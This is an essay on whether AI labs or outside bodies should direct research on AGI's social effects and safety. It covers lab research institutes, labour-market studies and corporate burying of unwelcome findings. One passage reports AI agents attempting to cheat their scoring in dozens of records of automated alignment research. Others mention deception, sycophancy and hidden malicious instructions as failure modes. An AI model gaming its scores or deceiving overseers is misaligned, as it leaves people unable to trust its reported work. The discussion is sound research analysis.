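# Who should direct research on the social effects and safety of AGI: the AI labs or outside institutions

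## What AI labs study about AGI's effects, and who decides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that several companies have said they intend to build it. People in the field call these companies labs, and the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The labs also do much of the research on their systems' safety and effects on jobs, politics and daily life. Their executives decide what the researchers study and how much of it the public sees.

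Universities publish more of this work than the labs do, but the labs' papers get more attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 795 papers on AI safety and reliability from six leading US universities and 383 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) between January 2020 and March 2025. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities. Citations don't measure quality, but they do mean that a researcher who builds on earlier AI safety work is often building on the work of a company that sells AI.

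### What counts as AGI

AI companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that operate with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most economically valuable work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses human cognition as the standard. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes scoring a system on each by the percentage of a sample of adults it outperforms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

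The disagreement took on practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that by some older definitions AGI was reached several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. While this remains unsettled, researchers study the models that people use now, or that labs are about to release, and treat them as the best available evidence about what comes next.

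### Safety research and social-impact research

Safety research covers how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A typical question is whether a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. Social-impact research covers how AI affects people and institutions, and a typical question is whether a company's model reduces the hiring of junior staff.

AI labs study both the social effects and the safety of AGI. Anthropic's agenda for its in-house Anthropic Institute (2026), for example, includes questions about how paralegals and junior analysts will learn their trades and whether AI favours the attacker in hacking and biology.

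Outside the labs, the two kinds of research developed in somewhat separate communities. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace AI safety to work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to behave as people intend, and AI ethics to the study of visible harms from systems already in use. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers valued studies with human subjects less than their sociotechnical colleagues did, and worked across disciplines less often. In every discipline, researchers valued such studies more than they practised them. About 71% of those surveyed were academics, and most were recruited through a single conference, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside the labs.

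### The six decisions behind a study

For a study to be carried out and have an effect, someone has to choose the question, fund and staff the work, grant access to data and models, design the study, publish it, and act on the results. An AI lab's management can make all of these decisions, whereas in university research they are divided among a funder, a professor, a data owner, a journal, and a government.

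An AI lab could study in-house whether its model reduces hiring of junior staff, and Anthropic has done something close to this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined the company's workforce and found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring.

Anthropic chooses which questions it studies. It drew up its research agenda with its staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. It invites outside comments but decides what to revise. The wording of a question also limits what anyone can learn from the answer. Wilmers and colleagues asked about hiring at Anthropic, not whether Claude reduces junior hiring among Anthropic's customers, which is a more commercially sensitive question.

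Executives also set the budget and headcount. At least two of the workforce study's four authors, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, work for Anthropic, which can move them to other projects.

AI labs differ from everyone else most in their access to data. Anthropic's researchers had employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, scorecards from hiring decisions and 17 long interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. They found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Their answers help explain the hiring figures, which prove little alone because Anthropic tripled in size over the year, and a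 company growing that fast might want experienced people anyway. No outside economist could have gathered the same material without the company's consent.

The research team designs the study, within whatever review its managers impose. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that companies and non-profits often lack the formal ethics review that universities require for research on people. Design can settle the answer as much as the data do, and the hiring question shows how:

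- Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory, drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. One of his tests compared unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates with unemployment among workers in less exposed jobs.
- Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarises research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations stood about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Reduced hiring explained most of the gap.
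- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US government household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. They found none even after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

These results can all be correct. McCrory and the Stanford economists agree that AI has not displaced workers across the whole economy. Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment among recent graduates, while the Stanford economists measured employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, using a different sample and comparison group, so their findings on young people can both be right even though they appear to conflict. The Stanford economists call the pattern they found descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. In mid-2026, a lab that wanted a reassuring answer and a critic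 who wanted an alarming one could each have reached it by choosing a defensible outcome to measure.

Researchers also choose which jobs to call exposed to AI. A language model could perform 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, according to a common theoretical measure. Anthropic built an alternative measure from records of what people use Claude for at work. Observed use is probably the better guide to what is happening now, but outsiders can calculate it only from data the company chooses to release.

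Executives also decide which studies to publish. Anthropic published its workforce study, including the finding that junior hiring fell. OpenAI says in its charter that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research becomes more important. Outsiders can't tell how many studies a lab has finished but not published.

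Acting on the result may mean anything from retraining a few employees to changing a product. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and a way of moving staff between roles, and its researchers concede that measures inside one company cannot solve the wider loss of entry-level jobs. Anthropic also asks in its agenda whether AI companies, in partnership with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as a central bank uses interest rates to moderate inflation. Currently, an economist who finds harm can recommend such a step, but only the company or a government can take it.

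### From full discretion to full compulsion

Between a lab that answers to nobody and a lab under legal orders lie several arrangements, which differ in how much they leave to the leaders' discretion:

- Internal team: employees do the research, and executives can start, redirect or stop it.
- Self-imposed commitment: the lab promises in public to do certain work, as OpenAI does in its charter when it commits to the research needed to make AGI safe.
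- Company grant to outsiders: the lab pays people beyond its staff, as Anthropic does with four-month fellowships under its own mentors.
- Negotiated access: an outside team brings its own question and agrees terms with the lab for the use of data or models.
- Third-party assessment: a separate body tests the lab's models or audits its practices and reaches its own findings.
- Legal duty: a statute obliges the lab to test, report or admit an auditor, a route that a few US states have taken.

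An arrangement can change who makes one of the six decisions without changing who makes the others. A grant lets outside researchers do the work, but the lab may still pick the topic. Negotiated access lets a professor choose the question, but Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. A law may force a lab to publish its test results without specifying which tests it should run.

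Some outside researchers avoid bargaining with the labs by using data from other sources. The Stanford economists used payroll records from ADP, so they did not need any lab's permission. Those records show whom an employer hired, but not whether it was using Claude, ChatGPT or neither. Researchers with such data can study AI and junior hiring in general, but not the effect of a particular company's model.

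### Why safety and social questions may need different answers

A lab can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, while the model is still on the company's own servers. Testers give it a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see whether it succeeds. Executives can still delay the release or add safeguards in response to the result. The testers need early access to the model and enough time to use it.

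Effects on work or politics appear only once a model is in use, because they depend on what millions of people and employers do with it over months or years. The shortfall in young workers' employment that Smith describes was 15% in the data for July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Nobody testing ChatGPT before its release in November 2022 could have measured it. Burnell and colleagues, who write about laboratory benchmarks, acknowledge that the cognitive test scores their method relies on are no substitute for trying a system in the work it will do. Conditions also change after release. Strauss and colleagues note that when another business builds a product on a lab's model, many of the safeguards in the lab's own app may be missing.

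In-use research also has the thinnest published record. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some papers, and their data stop before Anthropic's 2026 labour studies. Even so, the universities' figure is barely higher than the companies', which suggests that moving research out of the labs would not by itself fill the gap.

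The two kinds of question overlap somewhat. Anthropic has documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns, all safety problems that came to light in use. Researchers have also run large experiments with volunteers on emotional reliance on chatbots, and a lab could run such an experiment before a release. Still, the difference in timing affects what any reform could achieve. Requiring an outside body to test every model before release would not answer the hiring question, and ten years of publicly funded labour surveys would not stop the release of a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack.

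### Three positions

Some people would leave the research to the labs. They argue that only those who work with the newest models, and have the data and money that come with that work, can study the models well and in time. They also argue that lab leaders can quickly use a finding to make a product safer if they remain free to decide how to act on it.

Others hold that the public should not rely on research that company leaders control, because those leaders have a stake in the answers. In this view, leaders can shape the record even if every researcher is honest, by choosing which questions get staff and which results get published.

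A third group wants outside rules and independent checks. It would let the labs keep doing research but give some of the six decisions to people outside the labs, through measures such as public funding, guaranteed access for researchers, independent audits and legal duties to report.

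## The case for leaving the work to the labs

People who would leave this research to the labs argue first that the labs have better access to the models and to data on their use. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated its long-held view that safety researchers need close contact with frontier models, the most capable ones, and said the same applies to research on security, the economy and society. A lab's staff can study a model before its release and its usage records afterwards, while outsiders depend on what the company discloses.

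A lab can also act on what it learns, while an outsider can only recommend changes. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the team of that name turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements.

The labs can also pay for the research. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It also planned to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund if stockholders agreed. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit tied to OpenAI, has committed an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and direct work on AI and the economy, as Siddarth and Zaremba announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. But a company can pay for a study without running it, and part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to outsiders as grants. Anthropic's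 fund, by contrast, will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns.

The last argument for leaving the work to the labs is that rules adapt too slowly. Anthropic observes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulators and insurers take years to respond. A legislature that set the research questions now might choose the wrong ones. Dean Ball (2026), who runs a policy team at OpenAI, gives a recent example in *The Silent Consensus*. He describes an urgent effort in autumn 2026 to deal with flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's core software, and expects some other dangerous capability to need the same attention soon. A lab can change its agenda in a week, and Anthropic calls its own "a living agenda".

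This is a good argument against laws that prescribe particular tests. It is weaker against a law that requires labs to publish whatever tests they ran, because that requirement doesn't go out of date when the models change. A fixed agenda even helps with some social questions. Fairlie and Wu could compare recent graduates' unemployment across years because the US government had kept asking households the same questions.

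### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic put this reasoning into practice in March 2026, when it founded the Anthropic Institute to study what powerful AI will do to society. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, leads it and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic formed the Institute from three teams it already had:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.
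- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI.
- Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy.

The company also began work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system. Its founding hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, who leads the work on AI and the rule of law. A third, Zoë Hitzig, had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Her job is to connect Anthropic's economic research to how it trains its models, which no outside economist could do without the company's help.

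In its launch statement, Anthropic claimed that the Institute has "a unique vantage point" because it can use information that only the builders of frontier systems have. It promised to report candidly on what it learns. The agenda it published in May covers four areas, and this argument is stronger for some of them than for others.

The case for leaving the work to the labs fits best with AI-driven research and development, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic asks how to measure the speed of AI research, and how company leaders and governments could rehearse for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Only a lab can see how much its own researchers have sped up, and Anthropic has promised to publish more detail about that speedup.

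Under "AI systems in the wild", the Institute asks what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models. Claude's usage records would help answer this, but so would ChatGPT's and Gemini's, which Anthropic doesn't have. Under "threats and resilience", it asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper, and whether states and companies need a crisis hotline like the Cold War one between Washington and the Kremlin. Testing a model's hacking skills before release requires a lab's cooperation, but diplomats would have to design the hotline.

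The fourth area, "economic diffusion", covers who adopts AI and who gains from it. One question is what happens to an industry when three people can do work that used to take 300. Anthropic can see which tasks people give to Claude, and it plans to release that data more often and in finer detail as an early warning of disruption. It can't see the wages, profits and hiring of most of its customers, so a national statistics office may be better placed to answer this question than any lab.

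Anthropic says the Institute will shape the company's decisions as well as inform the public. It expects the Institute's work to reach the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and cites Project Glasswing, its effort to find and fix security flaws in software, as a programme that draws on such research. A separate Public Policy team promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls and infrastructure.

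### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI spreads similar work across several teams. Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor and former chief economist of the US Department of Commerce, became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024. He still held the post in August 2026, when he hosted the talk *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026) for OpenAI. The company's economists use large new datasets to study labour markets, firms and the wider economy, according to OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist*.

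Ball's team, Strategic Futures, is newer. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as someone who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and often criticised both the industry and the government. He started in July 2026 and reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team covers catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labour market, and relations between labs, governments and society. It works on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* likens the team to "an internal think tank".

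So far the team has mainly published essays. Ball launched its blog in August by asking how free societies can protect individual rights once AI can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people and may soon need it much less. Later posts include one on the future of the firm. Each post represents only its writer's views, which gives the writers some freedom but also means OpenAI has not committed itself to any of their conclusions.

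OpenAI also has a chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, who has co-written a paper on AI and international security. He took the title when the company disbanded the mission alignment team he had led, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Google DeepMind opened its DeepMind Institute in September 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote the institute's introduction with Shane Legg and James Manyika. The institute publishes essays, many by the company's own staff, on subjects from the value of work to keeping an AI system's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception.

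Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics, co-wrote two of the essays. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate and how skilled each one is, so tests of a single agent miss much of what matters. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies for managing economic disruption. A technical paper with the same title evaluates twenty-four with help from a group of AI agents. It favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level.

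Much of what the labs publish about society may be useful, but little of that work depends on closeness to a frontier model. A university economist could compare tax policies, and a political theorist could write about the balance of power, without seeing a lab's private data. If the case for leaving research to the labs rests on what only they can see, it doesn't apply to this work.

### Two studies that drew on a lab's resources

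In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI and what they hoped and feared from it. Anthropic calls it the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind. An outside team would struggle to recruit so many people, whereas Anthropic could invite them through its own product. But the participants were volunteers who already used Claude. A polling firm with a random sample of a few thousand would learn more about people who avoid AI or have lost work to it.

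The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. It covered ten common alignment failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

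The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

For each failure, the researchers scored methods by the geometric mean of three to five tests, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. They also threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the improvement carried over to a test they had kept hidden from the agents.

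On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while ideas from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. In all, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one. The conditions favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. When Anthropic compared the best method from each side on deception, the agents' was 20% better, a much smaller lead. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

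Most of this experiment could have been done outside an AI lab. Anyone can download the small models, which came from other organisations such as Microsoft and Meta, and Anthropic has released the software. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the hire of chips. A university department could afford that. It could also afford an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and 800 hours of their research cost about $18,000.

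Only Anthropic could have run the final test. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimates that it was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

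This test is the best evidence here for the argument from closeness, because it bears directly on whether weaker models can help make stronger ones safe. It also shows a drawback of relying on closeness. No outsider can repeat the test without the early version of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Working inside a lab

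Some of the researchers who worry most about AI have taken jobs at the companies building it. They may do so while believing that the technology could end human civilisation and that no private company should be in a position to take such a risk. They argue that working at a lab lets them test safety methods on the newest models, show the world when a model behaves dangerously, and develop cheap precautions that rival companies might copy. Some add that their own work can do good even if the company as a whole does harm.

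Ball makes a related argument about policy in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He predicts that the labs will shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and writes that his ideas about how they should do so would stay "hopelessly abstract" unless he joined one. He took a job at OpenAI on condition that nobody there could approve or edit his newsletter, though he accepts limits on discussing lawsuits and confidential plans.

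Critics reply that a company hires people to help it do what it is already doing, so if a lab is racing to build AGI, a safety researcher who makes its models more reliable helps it race. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The August study shows how the two overlap. A model that invents fewer facts, or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document, is safer and also easier to sell. A much cheaper way to align models could shorten the time between releases.

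Critics also worry that so many safety researchers now work at a few companies, particularly Anthropic. Researchers who work together may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer in public, and their presence may lead outsiders to trust the company too much.

Much of this disagreement is about what would happen if cautious people left the labs. Those who stay think that rivals who care less about the dangers would carry on and would find it easier to recruit. Clark makes a similar point about companies in the interview *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). Critics answer that the same researchers could do valuable work for governments, universities or non-profits, and that one fewer well-staffed lab would make the race less intense.

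Safety work often helps a company commercially, as critics say, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. Any slowdown would be worth more if researchers used the time to make progress on safety, and methods that a lab publishes can help people everywhere. The critics' case is stronger when a lab keeps its methods private or uses the time it saves to release models sooner. If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, the usual remedy for this collective action problem is an agreement or a law that binds all of them, which no single lab can supply.

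### Why closeness doesn't settle who should decide

The labs' closeness to the models is a good reason for their staff to run some of the tests, supply the data and help to interpret the results. But it doesn't justify letting their executives alone choose the questions or decide what the public reads. For example, a labour ministry could ask whether Claude reduces junior hiring among Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic's economists could help to answer the question.

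A defender of the labs can reply that people must see the newest systems to know what is worth asking. This argument has some merit and is a reason to give labs a say in the agenda. Anthropic's staff noticed early that AI was speeding up their own research, and an outside committee might not have thought to ask about that. But other people are the first to notice other effects, such as a teacher whose pupils have stopped drafting their own essays or a would-be analyst who can't find a first job. Anthropic accepts this when it calls its Institute "a two-way street" and says that what it hears from workers facing displacement will inform what it studies.

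The labs' advantage also comes partly from their own choices. Outsiders know less about how people use Claude because Anthropic decides how much to share. Anthropic's own agenda asks whether new tools could let "a broad set of people, not just frontier AI companies" study real-world use. A lab has good reasons to guard an unreleased model, which a thief could misuse, and its users' conversations, which are private. Those are reasons to make access secure and conditional for the lab's own employees as much as for outsiders.

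Some of those best placed to defend the labs' control don't claim that labs should work alone. Ball says in Hyperdimensional that he doesn't mean good AI policy work is impossible outside a lab, and he has written at OpenAI that no single company or industry can answer these questions. Anthropic gave money to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and said at the time that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours".

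The argument from closeness is weakest for decisions about what to publish. A lab may be right to withhold instructions for making a weapon, details that would identify a user, or a trade secret. But security, privacy and commercial secrecy would not justify withholding a finding that the lab's chatbot makes some people lonelier, or that the lab's customers have stopped hiring graduates.

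## The case against relying on research that company leaders control

If executives decide what their staff study and what the public reads, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring research record has been filtered. Critics can make this objection without showing that any lab has lied. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, writes that corporations determine which lines of inquiry are feasible, who can take part and how knowledge circulates. Varma says they seldom need to forbid anything because salaries, promotion and prestige already steer researchers towards work that suits the company.

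### The argument in five steps

The argument from leaders' discretion has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the knowledge needed to judge AGI's social effects and safety sits inside the labs.
2. The labs' leaders choose whether to look for it and whether to publish it.
3. Some findings would cost the company money or invite regulation.
4. Nothing outside the company compels its leaders to look or to publish.
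5. So the published record can't show how things stand.

The first two premises are true of the labs today, although the first has limits. Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot, and the Stanford economists studied young workers' jobs without any lab's help. But outsiders lack access to the labs' usage logs, unreleased models and internal studies.

The third premise is a prediction in the case of AI, because outsiders don't know what the labs' unpublished studies contain. The example of social media makes it a fairly safe one. Lawyers for 29 US states opened a trial against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by accusing it of concealing internal research on how addictive Instagram was to teenagers (Scottish Legal News, *US: Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers*). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that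 it had harmed children, though about $5 billion of that depends on whether its rivals take on similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

The fourth premise now has exceptions, because a few US states have put legal duties on the labs. But those duties concern safety, so a lab can still decide whether to study effects on hiring or loneliness.

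The conclusion is too strong for some research. Outsiders can repeat most of Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on alignment failures, for example, so it hardly matters who paid for it. The argument applies better to the record as a whole, because a reader who has checked every published paper still knows nothing about the unpublished ones.

The premises also don't establish that leaders will give in to the temptation. Critics need to show this only if they claim that the record is skewed, rather than that it could be. Their evidence that leaders give in comes mostly from other industries.

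### Burying findings, or never looking for them

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can shape the science of their own products without committing fraud. The four academics who wrote it focus mainly on social media, but they expect much the same in research on search engines and AI.

The simplest way for company leaders to control what the public learns from research is to keep an unwelcome finding private. A company is often the first to notice that its product does harm, because it knows the product, holds the data and hears from customers. Sometimes it can fix the fault cheaply, or announce it and pay for a recall. Leaders are most tempted to hide a finding when no remedy would preserve the company's profits.

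In the late 1970s, Exxon's researchers produced strong evidence of climate change, and their projections of carbon emissions and global temperature proved remarkably accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the company chose not to disclose the findings and that this led to decades of delay.

Technology companies may be even more likely to discover harm, since many of their products routinely record what users do. Their scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so a finding can stay private even if no one orders it suppressed. An economist at OpenAI who found that ChatGPT was reducing junior hiring would probably need the same approval to publish.

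In the best-known recent case, documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, revealed internal studies of Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta also found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. This doesn't prove that Instagram makes anyone ill, because teenagers who already have a problem may look for such content, but an outside psychologist would want to investigate the difference.

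A second Meta study became public through a lawsuit by US school districts. In 2020 the company and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of giving up Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then ended the research and never published the result.

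Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). He pointed to "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it. Fast Company reports that some Meta staff rejected a similar explanation at the time.

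The objection is reasonable, since nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also have doubts about such experiments, but they worry about the opposite error. Harm that builds up over years is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks, so a short break may make a platform look safer than it is. Meta could have published the study with its objection and let other researchers judge, but they learned of the study five years later, from court papers.

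A company can also avoid starting research, which is harder to expose than hiding it because there are no results to leak. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, to avoid regulatory trouble. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to documents made public in October 2026, Meta resisted internal efforts to study teenagers' health while setting itself the goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to mental illness.

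Companies have a case for keeping research private, since journalists and politicians do misread studies. A senior Meta data analyst made this argument to a Tennessee jury, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He said user research should stay internal because outside the company it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", as he thought had happened after a famous leak. But outsiders can misread flattering studies too, and Meta has published many of those.

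### Publishing the good news

Meta has published research crediting Facebook with helping people to grieve, live longer, feel better and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but argue that a reader who sees only these papers will overestimate Facebook's net benefit.

The same problem affects research on remedies. In 2023 Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several accounts at once. The bans came during a surge of hate speech in 2020 that also subsided on other platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Facebook has struggled with hate speech since its early days and has presumably tried many remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which it reports one that failed.

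An invented example shows how much selection can do. Suppose a lab completes 20 sound studies of its product, of which 10 find harm and 10 find benefit. It publishes 90% of the favourable studies and 30% of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see nine favourable studies and three unfavourable ones:

favourable share of the record = (10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Three-quarters of the published results are favourable, although the evidence was evenly divided and no published result is false. If 30 studies had found harm and only 10 had found benefit, the same publication rates would have produced nine published studies of each kind, and mostly unfavourable evidence would have looked balanced.

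Peer review wouldn't catch this, because all 12 published papers are sound. More research wouldn't fix it either. If there were 2,000 studies instead of 20, divided in the same way, the favourable share would still be 75%. But if readers knew that the lab had begun 20 studies, they could see that eight were missing and ask why. Medicine has registries of clinical trials partly for this reason, while journals that publish technology research typically don't require studies to be registered.

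The 90% and 30% are made up, and nobody outside the labs knows the real figures. They may be close, or a lab may publish its bad news more readily than its good news. University researchers also leave studies unpublished, but they work for many employers with different interests, so their omissions are less likely to favour one company's product.

### Designing a study to suit

A company can publish everything and still influence the answer through how it sets up a study, including where it sets the threshold for calling a result significant. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A team that tests 20 outcomes at that level should expect about one false alarm even if none of the effects is real, so careful researchers correct for the number of tests.

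Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the thresholds for statistical significance in three sets of Meta studies. Research on Facebook's benefits for well-being used a threshold of p below 0.1. Research on whether Facebook increased voter turnout used the conventional 0.05. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran jointly with academics, adjusted for multiple comparisons. In one of these, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015, but the adjusted figure was 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under either of the standards that Meta's researchers had used for benefits.

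The election researchers used the better method. Their paper also appeared 14 years after the well-being study and had different authors, so the contrast doesn't prove that Meta chose thresholds to hide harm. But it can still mislead someone who reads of a significant benefit in one paper and no significant effect in the other, and who may not realise that the second result had to meet a stricter threshold.

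The choice of what to measure matters as much. Twitter, now X, tested whether user-written notes could slow the spread of misinformation. Its researchers measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared, but by then most of the sharing had already happened, and interest in a post fades with time anyway. If the researchers had measured sharing over the whole life of a post, the notes would have looked much less effective.

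The research on junior hiring showed how much freedom researchers have to make such choices when they study AI. An outside team usually has to commit to one design, but a company with its own data can try several in private and publish the one it likes. It can even preregister that design as though it were the first it had tried.

### Blaming the users

Some research draws attention away from the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction" and give examples from several industries. Carmakers resisted safety rules by blaming pedestrians and drivers, and Coca-Cola paid for research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The findings of such research may be true and even important, which makes them hard to object to.

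A 2015 Facebook study of political polarisation argued that users' own choices were more to blame than the company's algorithm. Later industry research suggested that social media harms people partly because they believe it is harmful. Meta similarly attributes the improvement found in Mercury to what people thought about Facebook.

A lab studying emotional reliance on chatbots could ask which users are prone to become attached, or which features of the chatbot encourage attachment. Both are fair questions, but the first leads to advice for lonely people, while the second may lead to changes in a product that people pay for. A lab that studied only the first could publish every result without addressing the second, which is more awkward for the company.

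### How far the comparison with other industries holds

The histories of tobacco, asbestos and oil show that companies can bury research for decades. They don't show how often companies do it, because these cases are famous for the concealment, while few people cite a company that announced a fault and paid for a recall. Medicine provides more systematic evidence, since studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report greater effectiveness than other studies do.

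AI labs also differ from tobacco companies in that they can fix some of the problems their research finds. A cigarette maker couldn't stop its product from causing cancer and stay in business. But if a lab finds that its model makes up facts, it can train the model to do so less often, and customers will like the result. Labs therefore have a commercial interest in finding faults of this sort, and perhaps in publishing the fixes.

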